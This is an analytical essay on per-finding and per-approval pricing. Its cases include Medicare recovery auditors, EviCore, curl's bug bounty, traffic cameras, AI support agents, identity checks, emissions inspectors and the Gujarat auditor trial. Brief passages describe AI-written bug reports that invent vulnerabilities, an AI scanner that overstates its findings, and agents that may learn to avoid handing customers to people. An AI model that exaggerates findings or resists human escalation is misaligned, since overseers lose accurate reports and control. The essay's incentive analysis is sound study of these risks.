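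In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR, according to Hanson, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a Democratic attempt to repeal the program. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that the vote followed party lines. Congress then passed a temporary funding law that left WISeR running.

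That law expires on 11 December 2026. As of 7 December, Congress had not agreed on a replacement (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). The Senate was preparing a large package that might include healthcare measures, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, considered another temporary extension most likely. An extension would probably leave WISeR in place, as the last one did, unless lawmakers added a ban on the program. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and could try again to repeal WISeR, but President Trump could veto the bill.

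## Paying for each finding: auditors, insurers' reviewers, bug hunters and traffic cameras

Medicare was paying private firms to find mistakes long before WISeR. Since a pilot that began in 2005, recovery audit contractors have searched claims Medicare has already paid, for a share of the improper payments they find. Insurers, software projects and cities have also paid outsiders for finding problems, with very different results.

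### Medicare's recovery auditors

Medicare has traditionally given its contractors a fixed annual budget, but Congress required it to pay recovery auditors a percentage of the money they recover, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare’s Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program*. Four firms each covered about a quarter of the country. Their software flags suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical coder then usually reads the patient's records to decide whether Medicare paid too much.

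In 2011 Medicare let the auditors question whether hospital admissions had been necessary, and the money they reclaimed rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012. *Monitoring for Waste*, by the economist Maggie Shi (2023), compared hospitals within 100 miles of a border between two auditors' regions, before and after this change. The auditors checked admissions at very different rates, even though all of them were paid a percentage of the money they reclaimed (9% to 12.5%, depending on the firm). At one Oklahoma hospital, the auditor checked 1.44% of admissions, while the auditor across the border in Kansas checked an average of 5.42% at neighboring hospitals. Shi judged each auditor by how often it checked other hospitals in the same state, so that a wasteful hospital wouldn't make its auditor look aggressive.

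Hospitals admitted about 2% fewer Medicare patients for each additional percentage point of their admissions that auditors checked. Admissions stayed down even after the audits slowed. Shi estimates that Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it paid the auditors. At the lower estimate, 89% of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, and the auditors earned nothing from those. Paying per finding can therefore leave most of what monitoring achieves unrewarded.

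Adding hospitals' compliance costs to the auditors' fees cuts the savings to about $4 or $5 per dollar spent. Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 Medicare saved, mostly in 2011, when many were buying software and training staff. Shi's estimate leaves out what Medicare spent on hearing appeals.

To test whether the audits harmed patients, Shi used a 2013 rule that barred them if a patient's time in the hospital crossed two midnights. Someone who reached the emergency department at 1 a.m. was less likely to stay past a second midnight than someone who arrived at 11 p.m., so admitting the 1 a.m. patient carried a higher risk of an audit. Florida hospitals became slightly less likely to admit patients who arrived after midnight, and up to 25% less likely to admit those of medium severity. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days.

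This is only partly reassuring. The fall in admissions matched a rise in observation stays, and hospitals did not send more people straight home, so the result is limited evidence about what happens when a gatekeeper stops treatment altogether.

#### When a finding is overturned

During the pilot, an auditor returned its fee if it lost at the first level of appeal but kept it if it lost later, according to AAPC's *RACs Can No Longer Keep Fees After Losing Appeals, CMS Says*. Medicare now takes the fee back if the auditor loses at any level. Providers appealed 22.5% of the pilot's findings and won 34% of those appeals, HomeCare reports.

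Despite that change, about 800,000 appeals were waiting for a judge by mid-2014, according to Shi's *Appendix to “Monitoring for Waste”* (2023). Medicare paused most of the audits and offered to pay hospitals 68% of the disputed money if they dropped their appeals. Hospitals dropped almost 350,000 appeals in return for $1.5 billion.

CMS's current *Statement of Work* (2025) has more safeguards. The auditor can't collect its fee until the second level of appeal is over or the provider has missed the deadline. An independent contractor also checks the auditor's decisions every month. CMS expects 95% accuracy and adds 0.2 percentage points to the fee for each point above that.

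Suppose an auditor with a 15% fee makes 1,000 correct findings of $10,000 each. Perfect accuracy raises its fee to 16%, or $1.6 million. If it adds ten wrong findings that no hospital appeals, its accuracy falls to 99% and its pay to about $1,596,000. The auditor therefore loses slightly more from the smaller bonus than it gains from the wrong findings, provided the independent contractor recognizes them as wrong. WISeR's quality multiplier, by contrast, can leave a vendor better off after a batch of wrongful denials. But an auditor whose accuracy is already below 95% has no bonus to lose.

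Independent judges can also disagree with each other. In fiscal year 2013, the validation contractor put the auditors' accuracy at 96.4%, yet appeals overturned 9.3% of all their findings, according to RevCycleIntelligence. The contractor may have checked a different mix of cases, but it probably also applied a more lenient standard than the appeals judges did.

Two other features of the program would suit a company that pays someone to review its guardrail's logs. First, auditors also earn a fee for finding that Medicare paid too little. CMS reports that such cases made up $141.9 million of the $939.3 million they corrected in fiscal year 2011. The company could likewise pay its log reviewer for finding wrongful blocks as well as missed harms. Second, a wrong guess costs the auditor money. In 2011, 57% of manual reviews found no error, so the auditor paid for the review and earned no fee.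 Software that reads medical records cheaply would reduce this loss and weaken the auditor's incentive to choose records carefully. CMS requires auditors to get approval before they use AI, and it limits how many records they can request.

### EviCore's dial

EviCore, owned by the insurer Cigna, decides for other insurers whether to pay for scans, cancer treatment and other specialized care. Its reviews cover about 100 million people. In a 2024 investigation by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum, former employees described how the company moved its own threshold. Outsiders usually have to infer such changes from denial rates.

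EviCore's software estimates the chance that a request will win approval. If the chance is high enough, the software approves the request automatically. Otherwise it passes the request to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can deny it. Five former employees said that EviCore could adjust the cutoff, which some insiders called "the dial". To get more denials, it could review every request with less than a 95% chance of approval. To get fewer, it could review only those below 75%. On a risk score that measures the chance that a request won't be approved, these cutoffs would be 5% and 25%.

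Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate for its reviews. Under its more lucrative "risk contracts", EviCore takes over responsibility for paying the claims. If an insurer spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore brings the cost below that, EviCore keeps the difference or splits it with the insurer. It can keep up to the full cost of each scan it denies, whereas a WISeR vendor keeps about a quarter. But unlike a WISeR vendor, EviCore has to pay if the patient then needs a different test that the contract covers.

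According to the former employees, clients sometimes asked for more reviews, and sometimes for fewer after doctors or employers complained. But EviCore also adjusted the dial without clients' knowledge when its savings looked too small to justify its contracts. This complicates the earlier argument that the hope of renewal restrains a vendor. If the client judges the vendor by how much it denies, that hope adds to rejection bias, even under a flat fee. A guardrail vendor that sends the shop a monthly count of "threats blocked" would face similar pressure.

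Cigna replied that EviCore used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork. It said the teams that develop the algorithms and negotiate contracts work separately from the reviewers. That separation doesn't answer the main allegation, because moving the dial changes which cases reach the reviewers. EviCore also said it applies its medical guidelines the same way for every client.

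The testimony is good evidence that the dial existed and that people at EviCore moved it for commercial reasons. It is weaker evidence about the effect of risk contracts, because ProPublica did not compare denial rates under the two kinds of contract. EviCore's denial rate is almost 20% in Arkansas, compared with 7% for Medicare Advantage plans, but this gap does not establish the effect of risk contracts either, because EviCore specializes in expensive treatments that insurers have particular reason to question.

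Wrongful denials are also hard to identify, even afterwards. EviCore twice refused a heart catheter examination for Little John Cupp, an Ohio man who later died of cardiac arrest. ProPublica asked four cardiology experts about the case. Three thought the examination was appropriate, and one would not have recommended it. If experts with the full record disagree, an insurer can't easily write a contract that fines its reviewer for each wrong denial.

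Regulators have not filled the gap. Connecticut found more than 77 violations in 196 EviCore files and fined the company $16,000.

### Bug bounties and the cost of checking

A company looking for weak points in its software can hire a penetration tester, who attacks the software for an agreed time and usually charges for that time whether or not the attacks succeed. It can also offer a bounty, which pays outsiders for each valid vulnerability they report. The company pays no bounty for invalid reports, which makes this option look safer, but someone still has to read them.

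Curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, ran a bug bounty from April 2019 to January 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, reports in *The pressure* and earlier posts (2026) that the bounty produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, or about $1,150 each. For years, more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities, but that fell to fewer than 5% in 2025 as people began sending in reports that AI had written and sometimes invented.

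Three or four members of the security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, according to CoClaw, which cites a 2025 post by Stenberg. At a 5% success rate, the team had to read 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, which would have taken 30 to 240 hours of work. That work could easily cost more than the bounty.

The people sending the reports bore almost none of this cost. If an AI-written report costs $1 to produce and the average bounty is $1,150, it is worth submitting even with a one in a thousand chance of success. If each reporter also has to pay a $130 deposit, and loses it when the report is wrong, a report is worth submitting only if its chance of success is above about 10%.

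Stenberg considered an entry fee but rejected it because international payments and refunds would be a burden and the fee would deter some people with genuine findings. These objections matter much less to a company with one testing vendor under contract, since it can deduct the fee from the vendor's next invoice.

Curl tried other remedies before ending its bug bounty. LWN reports that the project asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. In its notice ending the bounty, Curl said the money gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

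Later events suggest that money was only part of the problem. Submissions fell at first. In March 2026 curl returned to HackerOne, the platform that had hosted its bounty, without offering rewards. Reports soon arrived at more than one a day, about twice the 2025 rate, yet the share of real vulnerabilities recovered to about 15% or 16% (daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*). Nearly every report showed signs of AI. The tools had probably improved, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain in quality came from dropping the bounty. In HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, also had no comparable rise in reports in the year before curl ended its bounty.

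#### Who decides what counts as a vulnerability

In November 2026 a free scanning service from the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 "security vulnerabilities". Curl's team accepted five, as Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). It classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs, and one as completely wrong. At a hypothetical $1,000 per vulnerability, the bill would have been $45,000 by the scanner's count and $5,000 by curl's.

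Anthropic had no fee at stake, so findings can be exaggerated even without a bounty. The findings still had value, since 41 of the 45 pointed to a real problem of some kind. The same service had also found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time.

The case also shows why the buyer isn't an ideal judge of findings. Curl's overloaded maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. They had good reasons, but if they had been paying for each finding, the change would have cut the vendor's income. Curl now handles less serious reports in public, where anyone can object to the maintainers' decision.

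An AI testing firm that charges only for "confirmed" findings would have to settle who confirms them. A scan of curl with an Anthropic model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which curl's team accepted one (*curl Removes Bug Bounties*).

Paying for time avoids that dispute, but it doesn't guarantee that the time is used well. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits worked on curl for a week in June 2026 and listed 22 issues. The curl project was soon treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability (Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 June 2026). The other 21 weren't necessarily false alarms, because the list included issues of varying severity.

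### Red-light cameras

Traffic camera findings are much easier to check. In San Diego, an outside company ran the cameras and processed the photographs, but the police reviewed each violation and issued the ticket (City of San Diego, 2007). Paying camera companies per ticket still caused problems, because a correct ticket does not necessarily make a road safer.

Los Angeles gave its camera company a list of 800 intersections with accident problems. The company, which earned $60 from each $271 ticket paid, surveyed them by video to find which had the most red-light violations (Los Angeles Times, 2001). It said it needed a high volume of violators to recover its costs, according to Automotive Fleet. The intersections with the most violations may not have the worst crashes. Similarly, a monitoring vendor paid per confirmed incident has a reason to look where incidents are common, even if those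 incidents are trivial.

A more serious worry is that per-ticket pay discourages longer yellow lights, which reduce violations by giving drivers more time to stop. PIRG's *Caution Red Light Cameras Ahead* says that contracts in several California cities limit the government's control over signal timing. But the California State Auditor examined seven local governments in 2002 and found that they had generally followed state standards for yellow lights. Only two had earned significant revenue from their cameras. The contracts may have created a bad incentive, but this sample offers little evidence that governments acted on it.

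San Diego stopped paying per ticket after it lost a lawsuit brought by 292 drivers, who objected to the camera operator's $70 share of each $271 ticket (Automotive Fleet, 2002). For contracts made from 2004 onward, California then prohibited payment based on the number of tickets or a percentage of their revenue.

Some cities adopted "cost-neutral" contracts, which keep part of the old incentive. The city owes a fixed monthly fee but can delay payment if ticket revenue doesn't cover it. If the fee is $5,000 and each ticket brings the city $100, the company collects more with each of the first 50 tickets and nothing extra after that. A guardrail contract that lets the buyer withhold the fee until the product has "paid for itself" would have the same effect.

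Cities can share the vendor's bias toward more tickets. In Suffolk County, New York, half of the ticket revenue went to the camera company, according to *Governing*, so neither side had a financial reason to want fewer tickets. A newer California option is meant to change the city's incentives too. It sets the fine for a first offense at $100 rather than nearly $500 and requires cities to spend the revenue on safer streets and publish reports (Verra Mobility's *California's Red-Light Camera Law*, 2026). The City of Sacramento says it is choosing camera sites by collision history, not revenue, and will review the signal timing at each site before installation.

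### Where a fee per finding could work

Paying for each finding seems to work better when findings are easy to check, the checker is independent, and the vendor loses something when a finding is wrong. None of the four cases fully meets all three conditions.

| Arrangement | Cost of checking a finding | Who judges it | What a wrong finding costs the vendor or reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery auditors | High | Appeals judges and a separate accuracy contractor | The fee, some bonus and the cost of the review |
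| EviCore | High | EviCore's own doctors, unless someone appeals | Usually little |
| Curl's bounty | High | Curl's security team | Almost nothing |
| San Diego's cameras | Low | The police | Little beyond processing the photograph |

The evidence of value is strongest for the recovery auditors, who are also the only ones of the four who clearly lose money when they are wrong. Losing money for errors may be part of the reason, but the four cases differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most.

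Guardrails are poorly suited to this kind of payment. If the vendor earned $0.10 per block, a $1 human check would cost ten times the fee, and it would come after the customer had been turned away. A monitor that looks for improper refunds after they are made is a better fit. The shop might pay $20 for each one found, check it against the courier's delivery record, and deduct $5 for each false accusation. The vendor would then gain from reporting a case only if it was more than 20% likely to be right. The shop would save $25 each time it rejected a correct finding, so an outside reviewer could settle disputes. The shop would also need to pay a base fee to keep the vendor watching after most of the thieves had given up.

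## Paying for each approval or completed task

Companies that sell AI agents usually supply some of the guardrails that can stop those agents. If such a vendor charges for each completed task, it loses a fee whenever a guardrail blocks a task or hands it to a human. This gives the vendor the same bias toward approval as the approval fee in the shop example, even though nobody has agreed to pay for approvals.

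### An unpaid handover

Suppose the shop hires a support agent at $0.99 per resolution, the price of Intercom's Fin, and pays nothing when the agent hands a customer to a person. A customer wants a refund for a parcel that the courier says it delivered. The agent can grant the refund or pass the request to an employee, who spends $5 worth of time on it and always decides correctly. A wrong refund costs the shop $50. (The $5 and $50 are hypothetical.)

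| Chance that the refund is wrong | Shop's expected cost if the agent grants it, including the fee | Shop's cost if an employee decides | Vendor's fee for granting it | Vendor's fee for a handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.99 | $5.00 | $0.99 | $0 |
| 8% | $4.99 | $5.00 | $0.99 | $0 |
| 20% | $10.99 | $5.00 | $0.99 | $0 |
| 50% | $25.99 | $5.00 | $0.99 | $0 |

The shop would want an employee to see any request with more than about an 8% chance of being wrong. But the vendor earns more if the agent grants the refund, however doubtful the request is. When the chance of being wrong is 20%, granting the refund earns the vendor $0.99 and costs the shop $5.99 more than handing the request to an employee.

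The table assumes that the vendor collects its fee even when the refund is wrong. That is realistic, because a thief who has received $50 has no reason to complain or ask for a human. An honest customer whose refund the agent refuses may do both, and then the vendor earns nothing. The fee therefore gives the vendor a reason to grant a doubtful refund rather than refuse it or hand it to an employee.

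Intercom doesn't charge if a Procedure (a set of steps the buyer has written for Fin) fails to complete, so it would presumably lose its fee if a guardrail stopped a refund partway through one. But Intercom does charge for a handover that the Procedure itself calls for, and the buyer can use this to reduce the bias. If the shop's Procedure sends every refund above $40 to an employee, Intercom earns $0.99 from each handover and has no reason to resist it. Intercom would probably earn nothing if the buyer entered the same instruction as a general escalation rule for the whole account.

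A vendor could also weaken a guardrail unintentionally. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest that AI agents may acquire their provider's goals through training. If a vendor keeps the versions of its agent that resolve the most conversations, it may end up with one that is less likely to hand customers over to a person.

This conflict is inferred from the payment rules, not from any vendor's conduct. Vendors disagree about how serious it is. Decagon sells support agents at a fixed price per conversation or a higher price per resolution, with no charge for escalations. Jiang (2024), in *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*, writes for Decagon that under per-conversation pricing the company is "not incentivized to push partial resolutions or sidestep tough cases". This is a sales argument, but it also criticizes per-resolution pricing, which Decagon itself offers. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for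 AI agents* argues that a vendor paid only for completed tasks has the same interests as its customer.

Intercom makes a similar case in Built In's *In an AI-Driven Economy, What Are Customers Actually Paying For?* (2026). It credits the pricing with faster improvements to Fin, because "every failure was measured in lost revenue". This is plausible, but Intercom loses the same revenue when Fin is right to hand a case to a person. Improving the agent and loosening its guardrails both raise the number of resolutions, and loosening the guardrails is usually cheaper.

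### Identity and age checks

Some age and identity check vendors charge for each approval. AgeChecker.Net's *Pricing* page lists $25 a month plus 50 cents for each customer whose age check it accepts, with no charge for those it declines. Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities* lists €1.25 per "successful verification" of an identity document and selfie, though "successful" might only mean that the check was completed. iDenfy's yearly contracts for identity checks charge either for every completed check or, at a slightly higher price per check, only for approvals. CheckID, sold on AWS Marketplace, charges for both passes and failures because, its seller says, a failed check "still did its job".

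If AgeChecker.Net accepted 20 more doubtful customers for a tobacco shop, it would earn another $10, and the shop would risk selling to minors. These prices show that the incentive exists, but they aren't evidence that any of these companies acts on it.

iDenfy's *KYC Pricing Models* makes a good argument for paying by approval. (KYC stands for "know your customer", the identity checks that the law requires of banks and some other companies.) When the buyer pays for every check, a fraudster who tries ten fake documents costs it ten fees, and an honest customer who needs three attempts costs it three. The buyer may then screen less thoroughly to save money. When the buyer pays only for approvals, "tighter screening no longer costs you more".

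Paying per approval would help with buyers who check less under usage pricing. However, it gives the vendor a reason to check less strictly, because the vendor bears the cost of every check and earns money only from approvals. iDenfy's article doesn't discuss this. But a vendor that pays for retries also has a reason to help an honest customer with a blurry photo pass the first time, which should reduce wrongful blocks. Since iDenfy sells its checks under both usage and per-approval contracts, comparing how often forged documents get through under each would be a fairly direct test of approval bias, provided the buyers were similar.

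### Inspectors who compete for customers

Approval bias can also arise when the fee is the same for a pass and a failure. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. But drivers were 11% less likely to return to a station the next year if it had failed their car. Most stations also did repairs, and repairs and servicing on a single car could exceed $2,000 a year, so losing a customer cost a station far more than the price of a test.

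Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so for each additional rival, stations passed roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and utilities, did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. Because these stations had no customers to lose, this result supports the view that competition caused the leniency.

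The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect vehicles in each area. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to study the effect of a competitor's entry. The pass rate for smog tests at existing stations rose by about 5 percentage points from an average of 90%, so they rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the competitor arrived, which suggests that stations were building a reputation for easy passes.

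The increase was largest where one company had previously had a monopoly. That may explain the small effect in New York, where many drivers already had several stations to choose from. Barahona and colleagues also found that air pollution rose by about 20% after a competitor entered. This is surprisingly large, and a Californian study they cite found that repairs after failed tests had no measurable effect on air pollution.

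A stricter limit may not help if the inspector can influence the reading. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied a state that tightened its emissions standards. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rules changed. A guardrail buyer who lowers the threshold could have a similar problem, because the vendor controls the model that produces the scores.

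A driver bears very little of the harm from a polluting car, but the shop loses $50 from each missed harm, so it has no reason to look for a lenient vendor. However, a company that installs a guardrail only because a client or regulator requires one might well prefer a lenient vendor.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to reduce this bias comes from Gujarat, India, where certain industrial plants had to hire and pay an auditor to measure their pollution. The auditor visited three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomized trial with 473 of these plants, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

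Under the existing system, many auditors appear to have made up their readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, would have cost roughly 40,000. The researchers hired independent engineering colleges to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

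The researchers randomly chose 233 of the plants for a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- The colleges re-checked a random 20% of readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

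The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better auditors joining the new system.

Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

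The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and continue as before. Re-checks alone would give only a weak incentive if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract business. The accuracy bonus has some separate evidence behind it, since reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the plants under the new system when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomize its timing.

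The shop could apply part of this to its support agent without anyone's permission. It could pay the same fee for a handover as for a resolution, and have someone outside the vendor re-check a random sample of the refunds the agent granted.

### When a vendor might resist the bias

As in the shop example, the hope of renewal can outweigh a few extra fees. The personal finance company Rocket Money handles more than 60,000 support conversations a month, and Intercom's Fin resolves 68% of them, according to Built In. At $0.99 per resolution, Intercom earns about $40,400 a month. If a looser guardrail raised the resolution rate to 70%, Intercom would earn about $1,190 more a month, but a 3% chance of losing the account would cancel that gain.

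Intercom also sells annual blocks of resolutions in advance. Until a buyer has used up its block, an extra resolution brings in no new money, so Intercom has less incentive to loosen the guardrail. Some incentive remains, because a buyer that uses its block faster will probably need a larger one next year.

The hope of renewal restrains a vendor most when the buyer suffers from errors and notices them quickly. A customer who gets a wrong answer about delivery times is likely to complain within days, but the shop may never find out that a refund claim was false. In emissions testing, the testing stations' desire to keep customers causes the bias, because the customers want to pass.

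Reputation could help too. Duflo and colleagues think auditors have better incentives in markets with only a few firms, but add that recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without regulatory oversight. Chilean inspection companies became more lenient even though they could lose their licenses for it. Barahona and colleagues therefore recommend either choosing a single company by competitive tender to do each area's inspections or assigning drivers to particular stations.

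### Evaluators paid by AI developers

AI developers sometimes hire outside firms to test their models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. If the developer chooses the firm, pays it and decides whether to rehire it, the firm has much the same incentives as the Gujarat auditors had under the old system. This is an inference from other industries, and it doesn't show that any firm has softened a report.

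A similar reform would have developers pay into a common fund. An independent body would then assign the evaluators, pay them a flat fee that covers the work, and have a second evaluator repeat a random fifth of the tests. If an evaluator misreported five of 50 tests, repeating ten at random would have about a 69% chance of including at least one of those.

Re-checking an AI evaluation is harder than re-checking a pollution reading. Whether a test reveals a dangerous ability depends partly on the evaluator's skill in drawing it out, so two honest evaluators can disagree. The second evaluator would need the same version of the model and similar tools and time. A bonus for matching the second evaluator's results could also penalize a firm for finding something the second evaluator missed. The independent body should therefore let the first firm demonstrate its finding before cutting the bonus.

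Random assignment may also be difficult if only a few firms are qualified. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, and this suggestion probably applies to AI evaluators too.

Until such a system exists, the Gujarat results suggest two warning signs: a fee too low to pay for the tests in the report, and a large number of results just inside the developer's own safety limits. In Gujarat, auditors reported 73% of their particle readings as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range.

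More accurate evaluations may not make models safer unless someone acts on them. The Gujarat regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases where the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. Fear of these penalties is probably why the dirtiest plants cleaned up once the audits became more honest. A developer that can release its model regardless of the evaluation has less reason to fix what the evaluator finds.

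## Making the vendor pay for what it misses

A vendor paid for each approval has less reason to pass doubtful cases if it also has to pay when one of them goes wrong. The vendor can take on that cost through a guarantee, a warranty or an indemnity, or the buyer can pay an insurer to cover it.

| | Who pays | What triggers payment | Usual limit | Common exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The vendor | A case it approved turns out to be bad | The value of that case | Late claims, other kinds of loss |
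| Warranty | The vendor, sometimes with an insurer behind it | The product is defective or fails to stop a covered attack | Repair or replacement, or a fixed sum | Poor maintenance by the buyer, attacks outside the stated kinds |
| Indemnity | The vendor | Someone else makes a claim against the buyer | A cap, often tied to fees | Misuse, or safeguards the buyer switched off |
| Insurance | An insurer, for a premium | A loss the policy covers | The policy limit, less a deductible | Risks the insurer cannot price |

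Companies use these names loosely, so the terms of a contract matter more than its title. Woods and Wolff (2024) organize their history of cyber risk transfer around four challenges: coverage, solvency, data collection and incentives. A buyer can likewise ask of any of these arrangements which losses count, whether the payer has the money, whether anyone knows enough to set a price, and how the cover changes behavior. Card fraud guarantees do fairly well on all four.

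### Card fraud

Riskified takes a percentage of each online order it approves and covers any fraud losses on those orders. According to its annual report to US securities regulators (*Form 20-F*), it reviewed orders worth $155.1 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $344.6 million, or about 22 cents per $100 of orders. Reimbursements cost it $143.2 million, or about 9 cents per $100, and have equaled 40% to 42% of its billings in each of the past three years. Signifyd, a private competitor, sells a similar guarantee.

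On its own, this arrangement would make the vendor far too strict. Suppose a merchant sells a $200 jacket that cost it $140, and the vendor's fee is 0.25%, or 50 cents. Turning away an honest buyer costs the merchant $60 in profit, and selling to a thief costs it the $140 jacket. Without a guarantee, the merchant should accept any order with less than a 30% chance of fraud. The vendor earns 50 cents from an approval and risks $200, so it would refuse any order with more than about a 0.25% chance of fraud, which is 1/120 of the merchant's threshold.

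Riskified's contracts deal with this by setting a minimum approval rate, which limits how strict the vendor can be. If the minimum is 97%, the vendor has to approve at least 970 of every 1,000 orders, and it makes money by choosing the right 30 to refuse. The guarantee rewards accuracy because the vendor saves $200 each time a better detector lets it refuse a thief instead of an honest customer.

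The right minimum approval rate depends on how much fraud there is. If 50 of the 1,000 orders were fraudulent, a vendor held to 97% would have to approve at least 20 fraudulent orders. Riskified reports that it lowers merchants' approval rates in real time when it sees riskier orders, so its minimums presumably leave some room for this. It also charges more for riskier markets and bases its fee partly on the approval rate it promises. A merchant can override a refusal at its own risk.

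Riskified claims that its minimum approval rates are typically higher than the rates merchants had before hiring it. The claim means more because Riskified pays for the fraud it approves. A vendor paid only for approvals could match those rates by approving everything.

#### Why the guarantee works

Missed fraud is unusually easy to trace. A cardholder who sees a strange charge has a good reason to complain, and the bank reverses the payment. The merchant then receives a dispute with a date, an amount and an order number. Riskified's contracts generally allow claims for six months after approval, and more than 90% of chargebacks arrive within 90 days. The average order it approves is worth less than $200, so a single mistake costs little. Large fraud attacks usually hit one merchant or industry rather than all of Riskified's customers at once.

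Riskified may also have to pay for false fraud claims. A customer who regrets a purchase can tell the bank that someone else made it, and Riskified often cannot distinguish this "friendly fraud" from a purchase that someone else did make. It can contest a chargeback and recover the money if it wins. The losses it doesn't recover give it a reason to refuse customers who look honest but might later lie.

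The guarantee leaves out several losses. Merchants have generally borne the losses from disputes that don't involve fraud, although Riskified is starting to cover some of them. When Riskified refuses an honest customer's order, the merchant loses the sale and nobody compensates the customer. The guarantee also doesn't extend to all of Riskified's products. For example, Riskified typically charges a fixed fee per transaction for Policy Protect, which looks for abuse of refunds and returns.

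That last exclusion matters for the online shop in the earlier examples, whose main worry is false refund claims. Riskified has data on more than a billion shoppers, but it normally sells refund screening by usage, while its card fraud screening comes with a guarantee. The most likely reason is that a false refund claim doesn't produce a bank dispute. If the shop believes a thief who says a parcel never came, nobody else has a reason to complain.

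Riskified warns that its costs are hard to predict when it enters a new industry or country, and that criminals are using generative AI to commit fraud in new ways. Some rivals charge less for risk scores that come without a guarantee. Riskified has never made an annual profit, and it lost $27.6 million in 2025. Merchants usually receive their reimbursements as credits on future invoices, so they depend on the company staying in business.

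### Breach warranties

Since 2014, security firms have voluntarily offered to pay for some of their failures. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) treats these warranties as an experiment in making software vendors liable. As with used cars, the seller knows more about quality than the buyer does. In theory, a generous warranty is a sign of quality, because a seller of bad products would lose money on it.

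In *Cyber warranties* (2020), Woods and Moore examined the terms of 15 warranties to see whether they transferred enough risk to vendors for this to work. Ten only promised to repair or replace a defective product. The other five covered some of the consequences of an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million. Four paid costs such as notifying customers and hiring investigators, and the fifth paid only ransoms. None of the 15 covered regulators' fines or claims by other people.

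The exclusions ruled out many ordinary attacks. A backup provider would not pay for breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. A firm that reviews source code covered only vulnerabilities that were already public, and listed 122 of them. A monitoring company paid only for "APT activity", meaning intrusions by sophisticated, persistent attackers. Woods and Moore point out that this is odd, because cruder attackers should be easier to detect.

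Some of these exclusions are reasonable, since a code reviewer can't reasonably promise to find every unknown flaw. But they make warranties hard to compare. Most of the buyer's duties were also vague, such as "proper maintenance", so a vendor could easily dispute whether the buyer had met them.

The more generous warranties tended to have more specific conditions. One required a fresh security analysis whenever the buyer changed the software. Another required the buyer to give up the right to change the product's settings, so that the vendor could configure it. A guardrail vendor with the same control could set the threshold as strictly as it liked. A stricter threshold would reduce the missed attacks the vendor has to pay for, but the buyer would lose the honest customers who were blocked.

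Evidence on payouts is scarce. Coalition, a cyber insurer, reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive said in 2022 that the company had paid no claims in the four years since it announced its warranty. Coalition takes this as proof that warranties are largely marketing, but it has an interest in saying so because it sells the fuller cover that a warranty might appear to replace. The lack of payouts could also mean that the product worked, that the terms excluded most breaches, or that customers didn't bother to claim. Coalition also warns that a vendor may have withdrawn its warranty by the time a customer needs it.

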